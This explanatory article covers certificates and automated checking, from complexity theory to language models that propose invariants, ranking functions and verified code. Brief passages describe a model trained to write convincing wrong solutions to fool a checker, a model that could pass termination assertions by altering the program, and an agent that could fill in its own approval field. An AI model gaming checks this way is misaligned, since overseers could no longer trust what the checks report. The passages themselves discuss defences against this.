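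| Planner | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized puzzles such as Sokoban despite the random names, so it may have drawn on examples from its training. But it did almost as well with random names on the four kinds of task it never recognized. The models used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which run on a single processor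 core and often finish within seconds.

People can use VAL to discard invalid plans, but it can't check a model's claim that a task has no plan. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) uses VAL to check model-written plans. When a task asks for an optimal plan, it also compares the plan's objective value with the best value found by a conventional planner, so that planner becomes part of the trusted base.

### Valid for the wrong task

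A validator checks a plan only against the description it is given. The description in the van example does not mention fuel, so VAL would accept the plan even if the real van had an empty tank. People may also use a language model to write the description, which adds another source of error. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating informal goals from video game testers into PDDL. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. If a wrong translation is still a well-formed goal, a planner can find a valid plan for something the tester did not want.

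*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models with Planner-in-the-Loop* (2026) presents a benchmark in which language models write PDDL descriptions from ordinary text and a planner tests whether the descriptions can be executed. This test can expose a broken description, but an executable one may still leave out something important.

Certificates of unsolvability have the same limitation. The proof that the parcel cannot reach the shop covers only the actions in the description, which may omit some that are possible in reality, such as carrying the parcel there on foot.

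## How short a certificate can be

The certificates described so far range from a nine-digit factor to proofs of thousands of terabytes. Complexity theory studies how long a certificate must be in the worst case as the question gets larger. It counts checking as cheap if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which it calls polynomial time. Three classes of yes-or-no questions describe who can be convinced of what:

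- A question is in P if anyone can work out the answer in polynomial time without a certificate.
- A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a sound checker can confirm in polynomial time.
- A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of an NP question in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): does Facebook have 300 users who are all friends with each other? A list of the 300 names certifies a "yes", which a checker can verify by looking up all 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every set of 300 users, and nobody knows a short certificate that no such group exists.

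If P equals NP, finding a certificate is never much harder than checking one, at least by this measure. Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a program could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. NP would also equal coNP, because a program that answers every NP question quickly doesn't need a certificate for "no".

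### A short proof that a number is prime

A factor certifies that a number is not prime. For a prime, the obvious evidence is a long list of failed divisions, but in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For a prime N, it gives the prime factors of N − 1 and a number g. The checker raises g to certain powers and divides by N. For N = 31, the factors of 30 are 2, 3 and 5, and g = 3 works:

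| Power | Remainder on division by 31 |
|---|---|
| 3^30 | 1 |
| 3^15 | 30 |
| 3^10 | 25 |
| 3^6 | 16 |

Let 3^k be the first power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. Then k must divide 30. If k were less than 30, it would divide 15, 10 or 6, and one of the last three rows would also show a 1. So k is 30, and the first 30 powers leave 30 different remainders, which must be the numbers from 1 to 30 in some order. None of them shares a factor with 31, because multiplying each one by enough 3s gives a remainder of 1. So no number from 2 to 30 divides 31.

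The checker also has to know that 2, 3 and 5 are prime. For larger numbers, the certificate therefore includes a certificate for each prime factor of N − 1, then for the primes used in those, and so on. Cole's smaller factor of 2^67 − 1 needs

193,707,720 = 2³ × 3³ × 5 × 67 × 2,677.

The primes shrink quickly from one level to the next, so the total number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of digits in N. Finding the certificate can still be hard because it requires factoring N − 1. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes, which made the certificate unnecessary in theory.

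### Games and plans

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including many questions about games. Suppose two players make 20 moves each, with two choices every time. A producer could prove that the first player can always win by writing down a strategy, but the strategy would have to cover all 1,048,576 sequences of replies by the opponent. A program can try these one at a time and reuse the same memory.

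Deciding whether a classical planning task has a plan is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. If every solvable task had a short certificate of solvability, NP would equal PSPACE, which few researchers expect. The same holds for certificates of unsolvability, because a program that decides whether a plan exists can also decide, with the same memory, whether none does.

Some long plans have short justifications. For example, a few lines prove that the Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of discs, however long the plan is. But researchers doubt that any one format has short certificates for all tasks.

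### Pigeons and holes

In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as a polynomial-time checker that is sound and complete for unsatisfiable formulas. They showed that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every such formula. If such a system exists, it works for every coNP problem, because each one can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then by definition unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates, and the program that checks them is a proof system.

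Proving that NP and coNP differ therefore means ruling out every possible proof system. Researchers began with weak ones, such as resolution, which has a single rule. From "x or A" and "not x or B", this rule derives "A or B", where A and B stand for the rest of each clause.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. With four pigeons and three holes, the formula has 12 variables, one for each way to put a pigeon in a hole. Four clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

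The proof of the lower bound uses near-solutions, in which n pigeons have separate holes and one pigeon is left out. Each near-solution must make some long clause in the refutation false. But each long clause is false for only a tiny share of the near-solutions, so the refutation needs exponentially many long clauses. Each clause that a standard SAT solver learns corresponds to a short series of resolution steps, so such a solver takes exponential time on these formulas however it chooses its trial values.

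Other proof systems avoid this problem by counting. Pseudo-Boolean proofs (also called cutting planes) add up the pigeon constraints to show that at least n + 1 places are in use, then add up the hole constraints to show that at most n are, which is a contradiction.

Extended resolution allows a short proof in a different way, by introducing abbreviations. The proof uses them to define a new arrangement in which any pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole of the last pigeon. This turns a solution for n + 1 pigeons and n holes into one for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole. Cook published this proof in 1976, and LRAT certificates can express it.

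Frege systems, which resemble textbook logic, also have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. These short proofs no longer exist if the nesting depth of "and" and "or" is limited.

| Proof system | Pigeonhole principle | Are some formulas known to need very long proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Exponential | Yes |
| Cutting planes | Short | Yes |
| Frege with limited nesting | Exponential | Yes |
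| Frege with limited nesting and counting modulo a prime | Unknown | No |
| Frege | Short | No |
| Extended resolution | Short | No |

### What AI has settled, and what is still open

Neither P versus NP nor NP versus coNP had been settled by early December 2026. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that P versus NP was still open, and a proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P and NP differ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of theoretical computer science results that OpenAI released in October, and none is about the length of proofs in logic. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a list of open problems dated December 5, still includes proving lower bounds for the fourth system in the table.

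AI did settle two related questions, the first of which concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For larger tables, there is a fast way to compute the determinant but no known fast way to compute the permanent. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this is the algebraic version of P versus NP. The original question is harder because programs can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

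By contrast, the second result showed that unsatisfiable SAT formulas with three literals per clause have certificates shorter than exponential, though still longer than polynomial. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving such formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments in less than exponential time, and a record of the algorithm's run is a certificate. These certificates are useless in practice. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

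Experts who have seen the same results disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. Fortnow believes P and NP differ but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, explains that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the one on permanents. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that a proof now felt "not far".

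### Questions that the producer cannot predict

A checker that can ask random questions can confirm claims for which nobody knows a short written certificate. Suppose a producer claims that the formula "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that its values for x and y in {0, 1} add up to 3. The sum-check protocol confirms this one variable at a time, using numbers that wrap around at the prime 101:

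| Step | Producer sends | Checker confirms | Checker picks | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1, the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | x = 5 | The sum for x = 5 is 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4y, the polynomial at x = 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | y = 2 | The value at (5, 2) is −3 |
| 3 | Nothing | 5 + 2 − 5 × 2 = −3 | | |

Now suppose the producer claims that there are four. The first message must be a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The true line is x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x = 0. The checker has 101 values to choose from, so the producer almost certainly has to prove another false claim. If the checker chooses x = 5, for instance, the producer must show that the sum is 11 when it is really 6. In the last step the checker computes the value itself, so the false claim is accepted with a probability of at most 2/101.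 A larger prime can make this probability as small as required.

With 300 variables, the sum has 2^300 terms but the protocol has only 300 rounds. A formula is unsatisfiable when the count is zero, so the protocol can confirm any coNP answer. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to all of PSPACE. By Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, a checker can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE through such conversations. A winning strategy for a chess-like game may be far too long to write down, yet a producer who has one can still convince a checker that it exists. Shamir's protocol needs many rounds, but Yupan Liu proved in November 2026, with help from AI, that two messages are enough if they are quantum.

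A transcript of a conversation between producer and checker convinces nobody else, because a producer who knew the questions in advance could have invented it. The producer may also need an astronomical amount of computation. Czerner and colleagues addressed the computation problem for unsatisfiable formulas with a protocol in which the producer's work is comparable to that of an older solving method based on resolution. The checker never has to read an enormous proof, but modern solvers use faster methods that the protocol doesn't cover.

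### Reading a few bits of a long proof

A producer can also write down in advance the answers to every question the checker might ask, which gives a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). By the PCP theorem of 1992, every "yes" answer to an NP question has a polynomially long proof that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If the claim is false, the checker rejects it at least half the time, whatever the proof contains. This works because the proof encodes the witness with polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, so a single error in the witness affects most of the proof.

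Such a proof is longer than the witness, and the producer has to fix it before learning which bits the checker will read. Joe Kilian solved both problems in 1992 with hashing, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The producer hashes the proof in pieces, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and sends that one to the checker. To reveal one piece out of a billion, the producer sends the piece and the roughly 30 other fingerprints the checker needs to recompute the final one. Silvio Micali then removed the need for the checker to send questions by using a hash of the earlier messages to choose them.

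A succinct argument is a certificate that can be a few hundred bytes long for a computation of any length. Cryptographers call it an "argument" rather than a "proof" because false claims can also have certificates that pass the check. Soundness depends on the assumption that no one has enough computing power to find one.

Some of the shortest certificates rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. They also rely on a secret number used during setup, and anyone who kept it could forge certificates. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished results that threaten cryptosystems now in use, but does not know which ones. Systems based on hashing avoid the curves and the secret, but they need longer certificates and have their own weaknesses. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov studied a well-known protocol that uses hashes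 to choose its questions, and showed how to construct, for any hash function, a computation for which the protocol accepts a false result.

The main drawback is the extra work for the producer. Around 2025, proving that an ordinary program had run correctly took very roughly 10,000 to a million times as much work as running it. For the Pythagorean triples proof, a succinct argument that the 16,000-hour check succeeded would replace 200 terabytes with a file smaller than a photograph. If producing that file took 100,000 times as much work as the check, one processor would need about 180,000 years.

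### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer language model to supply proofs that an ordinary, fixed checker can confirm. The model computed greatest common divisors and had to give the two multipliers from the extended Euclidean algorithm as proof. The checker is sound, so training affects only how many correct answers come with an acceptable proof.

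Models trained only on answers were almost always right but could not prove their answers. Training on examples of successful proofs let the model prove about 60% of its answers, and this rose to about 96% when the examples also showed the algorithm's intermediate steps. Amit and colleagues also described a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from whether the checker accepts its proofs. This method needs no example proofs but works only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. Greatest common divisors are an easy case because the proof is a single message that a well-known algorithm can compute.

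Most tasks have no sound checker to train a model against. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) therefore trained the checker too, using school mathematics problems. One model learned to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and another learned to write convincing wrong ones. The checker became harder to fool, and people with limited time also found the first model's solutions easier to judge. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day compared several protocols of this kind, including some for checking code. However, a trained checker is not guaranteed to be sound, so a future model may find a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

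### Certificates for what an agent is about to do

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes using succinct arguments for AI agents that pay invoices, book flights or deploy code. Before acting, an agent would have to supply a certificate that the action follows a formal policy. Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code.

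The scheme translates the policy into a polynomial that is zero when the policy holds and positive when it doesn't. The equation s = t becomes (s − t)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take a policy that an invoice's total must equal price plus tax, and that approver 1 or approver 2 must have signed it off:

(total − price − tax)² + (approver − 1)² × (approver − 2)²

The polynomial is 0 for an invoice with a price of 100, tax of 10, a total of 110 and approver 2. Changing the approver to 3 makes it 4, so the action breaks the policy. The agent uses a succinct argument to prove that it has data for which the polynomial is 0. The system receiving the request doesn't have to rerun the agent or see its private data.

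A policy can also require the steps of a calculation. In Gabbay's example, a table claiming 2² = 4 must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with each entry pointing to the one it depends on. A table with only the final answer fails, even though the answer is correct.

The trusted base includes the policy, the program that translates it into a polynomial, and the cryptographic settings. A valid certificate also doesn't guarantee that the data are true. The certificate for the invoice shows that the approver field contains a 2, but the agent could have filled in that field itself unless the policy also requires something like approver 2's digital signature. Gabbay presents the mathematics and a plan for using it, but leaves measuring the resources needed to produce certificates to future work.

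### Certificates with no limit on their length

For questions about programs, the difficulty can go beyond the length of the certificate. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program P ever stops, one could write a second program that runs P and then sorts its input. The second program sorts correctly exactly when P stops, so the algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

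This doesn't prevent anyone from certifying a particular program. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were meant to work. The inductive invariant for the loop in the first section is a complete certificate even though the loop runs forever. But no sound certificate format can cover all programs that never stop. If one did, an algorithm could run any program P while trying every possible certificate that P never stops, and eventually either P would stop or a certificate would pass the check.

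A program that stops always has a certificate, namely a record of its run. But no computable formula can limit the certificate's length in terms of the program's length, in any format. With such a limit, an algorithm could try every certificate up to that length and conclude that the program never stops if all of them failed, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

Mathematical proofs have no computable limit on their length for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) point out that finding a proof involves an unbounded search, while checking one doesn't. They concluded that settling open questions would remain hard for computers, including AI. The theorem still holds, but it is about an algorithm that must handle every statement, so it doesn't imply that any particular problem is out of reach.

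Run lengths can grow very fast even for very small programs. In 2024 an online collaboration proved in Coq that among Turing machines (simple imaginary computers) with five states and two symbols, the longest run that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, Pavel Kropitz had already found a machine that stops only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, 10^10^…^10. No one could store a record of that run, so the evidence that the machine stops is a mathematical argument about its behavior.

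## Invariants proposed by an untrusted learner

No algorithm can find an inductive invariant for every correct program, so many verification tools use a learner to propose candidates. The learner may be a simple search procedure, a neural network or a language model. A verifier tests whether each candidate holds at the start, whether every step preserves it and whether it rules out the bad states. If a test fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the learner uses to propose another candidate. Here the learner is the producer, the invariant is the certificate and the verifier is the checker.

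### A guess that fails and one that passes

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a loop like this one, where m is a positive whole number:

```
a = 0
j = 1
while j ≤ m:
    either a = a + 1 or a = a − 1
    j = j + 1
```

The claim is that a lies between −m and m when the loop ends. The learner might propose this claim as the invariant. It holds at the start, where a is 0, but the verifier finds a counterexample in the state m = 3, a = 3, j = 1. The loop never reaches this state, but the state satisfies the proposed invariant. One more pass can raise a to 4, so the proposal fails the test that each pass must preserve the invariant.

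A stronger guess is that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, where j − 1 is the number of passes so far, and that j lies between 1 and m + 1.

| Test | Why the stronger guess passes |
|---|---|
| Start | a and j − 1 are both 0, and j = 1 is less than m + 1 |
| One pass | a changes by 1 and the limit j − 1 grows by 1; the pass runs only if j ≤ m, so afterwards j ≤ m + 1 |
| End | The loop stops when j > m, so j = m + 1 and a lies between −m and m |

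When the researchers gave this program to GPT-4o, its guess left out the upper limit on j, so the third test failed because j could be any number above m at the end. When told only that its invariants were insufficient, the model proposed the claim itself as the invariant, which fails as shown above. The researchers' tool, LORIS, instead asks the model to prove that its guess is sufficient, and a solver checks each step of the proof. The solver rejected the step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1", and the model then added the missing limit.

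### What a bad guess costs

If the verifier is sound, a bad guess at an invariant wastes time but cannot get a false claim accepted. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quokka* for a method that runs two checks at the same time. The verifier checks whether the guess always holds at the chosen point in the program, and whether the claim holds if the guess is assumed. Both checks must succeed to prove the claim.

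In the paper's example, a program must never end with x = 700. The guess "x > 0" is true but doesn't help prove this claim. The guess "x leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7" is true and proves the claim, because 700 is a multiple of 7. A false guess fails the check of whether the guess itself is true. If the verifier finds a violation of the claim even while assuming the guess, the claim is false, since an assumption can only remove possible runs of the program.

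### From lists of conditions to language models

Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, starts with a long list of simple conditions. It repeatedly deletes those that fail at the start of the loop or after a pass, until the rest form an inductive set. If the list for the loop above contained "a ≥ 0" as well as the stronger guess, Houdini would delete "a ≥ 0", because `a` can be negative after the first pass, and keep the rest. But it cannot add a condition missing from the list.

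The ICE framework, which Pranav Garg and colleagues introduced in 2014, can construct new conditions from counterexamples. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, describe the three kinds it uses:

- a starting state, which the next guess must include;
- a state in which the loop has ended and the claim is false, which the next guess must exclude;
- a pair of states before and after one pass, where the next guess must either include both or exclude the earlier one.

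Pairs are necessary because the verifier hasn't established whether the program can reach the earlier state. In the example, the state a = 3, j = 1 leads to the state a = 4, j = 2, and the stronger guess resolves the conflict by excluding the earlier state. Some later learners fitted decision trees to such counterexamples, and others used reinforcement learning.

Language models can also draw on the program's text. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an early study, GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5% of 106 C programs, and for 84.9% with verifier feedback and other help. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) covers another early benchmark, Code2Inv, and lists 92 of its 133 small C programs as solved by a reinforcement-learning system and 107 by GPT-4 with a verifier. Reasoning models combined with SMT solvers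 have since solved all 133.

Recent studies, including those of LORIS, LimICE and Quokka, use larger benchmarks. Another is *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026), which describes VerIbmc, a system that runs entirely on a local computer. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) deliberately damaged correct invariants, for example by deleting a condition or shifting a limit by one. They then trained small models to recover the original from the damaged invariant and the verifier's error message. This raised the share of programs that one model could verify at the first attempt from 9.3% to 53.6%.

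| System | Model | Verifier | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | GPT-4.1 | Frama-C | 445 of 460, and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic |
| LimICE | DeepSeek V3.2 | SMT solver | 349 of 367, and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic |
| VerIbmc | GPT-OSS-120B | ESBMC | 431 of 499 |
| Quokka | GPT-5.2 | UAutomizer | 710 of 866 |
| Training on damaged invariants | Qwen3.5-4B | Dafny | 253 of 472 |

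These scores are not directly comparable. Most of LimICE's linear problems come from a collection of single-loop programs that average 18 lines. Quokka's programs average 52 lines and include some with multiple loops, arrays or pointers.

Much of the performance also comes from the software around the model. DeepSeek alone solved 195 of the 367 linear problems. LimICE breaks the task into smaller conditions and combines fragments that the model generates. It keeps a condition once the verifier confirms that every step preserves it, given the conditions already found. If the model stops making progress, a decision-tree learner takes over.

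Quokka's verifier, UAutomizer, can find invariants without a model, and it solved nearly all of the same programs that way. GPT-5.2's guesses added only one program with a 500-second limit, although they added 21 with a 60-second limit. The model helped more on a harder set, where UAutomizer alone solved nothing in ten minutes but solved 24 programs with the model's guesses. Wei and colleagues examined 50 guesses that had led to timeouts and found that only seven were false, while 19 just repeated the claim.

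Programs that need detailed annotations about memory are still difficult for language models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models with VeriFast, a verifier that requires such annotations. Of 2,727 outputs, 31.4% passed, but the rate was only about 12% for programs with loops.

### Proving that a loop ends

An invariant can hold forever, so it doesn't show that a loop ends. A ranking function does. It gives each state a whole number that is at least 0 whenever a pass begins and that falls with every pass, so the loop must eventually stop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give an example in which x and y can start as any whole numbers:

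```
while x > 0:
    x = x − y
    y = y + 1
```

The two-phase ranking function (−y, x) shows that the loop terminates. Each pass raises y by 1, so −y eventually becomes negative and stays negative. From then on, x falls with each pass. The value of x alone is not a ranking function, because x grows while y is negative.

The RAINFALL system has a language model insert a ranking function into the program as assertions, which UAutomizer then checks. In the paper's example, the model first proposes (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer rejects this with the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, where both expressions equal −1 although the loop has another pass to run. The model then corrects the second expression to x.

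A model that can edit the program can make the assertions pass by changing what the program computes, even by accident. If it replaces x = x − y with x = x − 1, x becomes a valid ranking function, but for a different program. RAINFALL therefore compares the edited program with the original before checking the assertions.

RAINFALL, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved that 333 of 358 C programs terminate. PROTON, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, proved 311. Together they proved 346.

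### A spring that comes to rest

For a physical system that changes continuously, such as a robot or an aircraft, a Lyapunov function can prove that a resting point is stable, meaning that the system stays close to it if it starts close enough. The function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increases as the system moves. If it strictly decreases everywhere except at the resting point, the system also returns there.

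Consider a weight on a spring with friction. Its distance from the resting point is x and its velocity is y. In suitable units, x changes at the rate y, and y changes at the rate −x − y. A natural first guess is V = x² + y², which is proportional to the energy. Its rate of change is

2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y².

This is never positive, so the resting point is stable. But at x = 1, y = 0 the rate is zero, because the weight is momentarily still at the end of a swing. The guess therefore fails the stricter test. Adding a mixed term and changing the coefficients repairs it:

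V = 3x² + 2xy + 2y² = 2x² + (x + y)² + y²

The sum of squares on the right shows that V is positive except at the resting point. The rate of change is now

6xy + 2y² + 2x(−x − y) + 4y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²,

which is negative everywhere else, so the weight comes to rest.

A barrier function proves safety instead. It is at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it increases wherever it equals 0, so the system cannot cross from the safe side to the unsafe one. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a two-variable system that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed a control rule and the barrier 1 − x² − y², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. It remained to prove that the barrier increases everywhere on this circle, but the formula contained a cosine,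 and the SMT solver cvc5 timed out. LLM2Cert then tried to write a proof in Lean, and its third attempt passed, showing that the barrier increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

### Exact checks and approximate ones

LLM2Cert accepts a certificate only if an SMT solver or the Lean kernel has proved every condition exactly. It certified 81 of 105 systems, on both stability and safety problems, and 57 when using only SMT solvers. Some earlier tools ignore a small region around the resting point or tolerate slight numerical violations. When Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates from such tools under the exact conditions, only 11 passed.

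Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, divide the search for a Lyapunov function between a small language model, which chooses the terms, and an optimizer, which sets their coefficients. For one system, the result was

90x² + y²(75e^(2x) + 36e^x + 20).

SLyM's acceptance procedure passed candidates for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature. It passed candidates for 41 when they came from a transformer that other researchers had trained in 2024 to write Lyapunov functions directly. The procedure combines formal checks with numerical sampling, so these totals are not counts of exact proofs.

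### Neural networks as certificates

The certificate can also be a neural network. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained small networks to serve as ranking functions for hardware. One example is a circuit that repeatedly fills and empties a buffer, and part of its specification is that the buffer becomes full again and again. A suitable ranking function decreases at every clock tick while the buffer is not full. If the buffer stopped becoming full, the function's value would have to decrease forever, which is impossible.

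They trained each network on simulated runs of the circuit and rounded its weights so that the checker needed only integer arithmetic. An SMT solver then looked for any single clock tick that broke the rule. With a limit of five hours per task, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools and 117 for the better of two academic ones. The networks' main hidden layers had only eight and five neurons, but checking still took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. In 2025 the same researchers trained networks to represent inductive invariants as well as ranking functions.

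Larger networks are harder to check because the solver has to handle the arithmetic of every neuron. According to Fu and colleagues, solvers often time out on neural Lyapunov functions for systems with only four to six variables. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for mathematical constructions. A network finds a candidate, and separate software rebuilds it as an explicit certificate that a small verifier can check without the network.

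### When the search comes up empty

Even a correct guess may be impossible to confirm automatically. If the conditions involve multiplying whole numbers of unlimited size, no algorithm can decide all of them. Other checks are possible in principle but too slow. RAINFALL allowed 60 seconds for each check, and the verifier ran out of time on five programs in one benchmark set. With ten minutes, it confirmed the ranking functions for three of them.

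The learner may also be searching a class of formulas that contains no solution. Fu and colleagues point out that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a tool limited to polynomials will never find a Lyapunov function for them.

A failed search is therefore no evidence that the claim is false. VerIbmc returns "unknown" when it runs out of attempts, and LLM2Cert returns "search exhaustion". A counterexample to a guess doesn't refute the claim either, since the program may never reach the state it describes, as with a = 3 and j = 1 in the first loop. Giacobbe and colleagues could not train a ranking function for any of the ten tasks based on a video controller, but the better commercial tool completed all ten.

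## Code and designs written by AI with a proof attached

A language model can write a whole program as well as its invariants. A person approves a specification, the model writes the code and any proof the verifier needs, and the user relies only on the checker's verdict. Here is a small example for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust:

```
fn max(a: u32, b: u32) -> (m: u32)
    ensures m >= a, m >= b, m == a || m == b
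{
    if a > b { a } else { b }
}
```

The person approves the "ensures" line, or postcondition, which requires the result m to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The model writes the code in braces. Verus turns both into formulas and uses the solver z3 to check whether any inputs break the postcondition. If the model wrote "a < b" by mistake, z3 would find a counterexample such as a = 1 and b = 2, and the model could try again.

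In Lean, the specification is a theorem. Separate programs can recheck an exported Lean proof, and two of them are themselves verified, as Lean's creator Leo de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

### Benchmark scores

VERINA, a benchmark first published in 2025, has 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model reported in *VERINA* (Ye, 2026) is OpenAI's o3, which wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but a valid proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, an AI system called Aleph has since scored 100%, and the benchmark's creators confirmed the result.

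VeriContest, from May 2026, has about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Its creators tested ten models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest scores:

| Task | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 92.18% |
| Write the specification | 48.31% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.95% |
| Do all three from a description in English | 5.29% |

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems to prove (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A second run, which tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first, also proved every theorem and reduced the recorded cost from $1,792 to $643.

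These results aren't directly comparable with the 13.95%, because the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and learn from Lean's error messages. But Opus 5.5 also did well on the original Verus task, solving 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs within ten attempts, 18 of them on the first. The reference proofs were public, so it may have seen them in training.

The Lean proofs also depend on the Rust code being translated correctly. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated programs for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the Rust code.

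Doing all three tasks remains much harder. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reported a success rate of 7.79% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems in November, though with the older Claude Opus 4.7. In *VeriBench*, coding agents have to decide what to prove, and their theorems covered at most 11% of the reference theorems.

Larger programs are difficult for AI agents even when people supply the specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In August 2026 the best agent wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 of them. On the harder projects, agents often broke proofs elsewhere by rewriting one function.

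A program can also meet its specification but be too slow to use. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system verified 75 of 100 easy competition programs, but only 32 of those passed the original tests. Of the other 43, 39 ran out of time and four ran out of memory.

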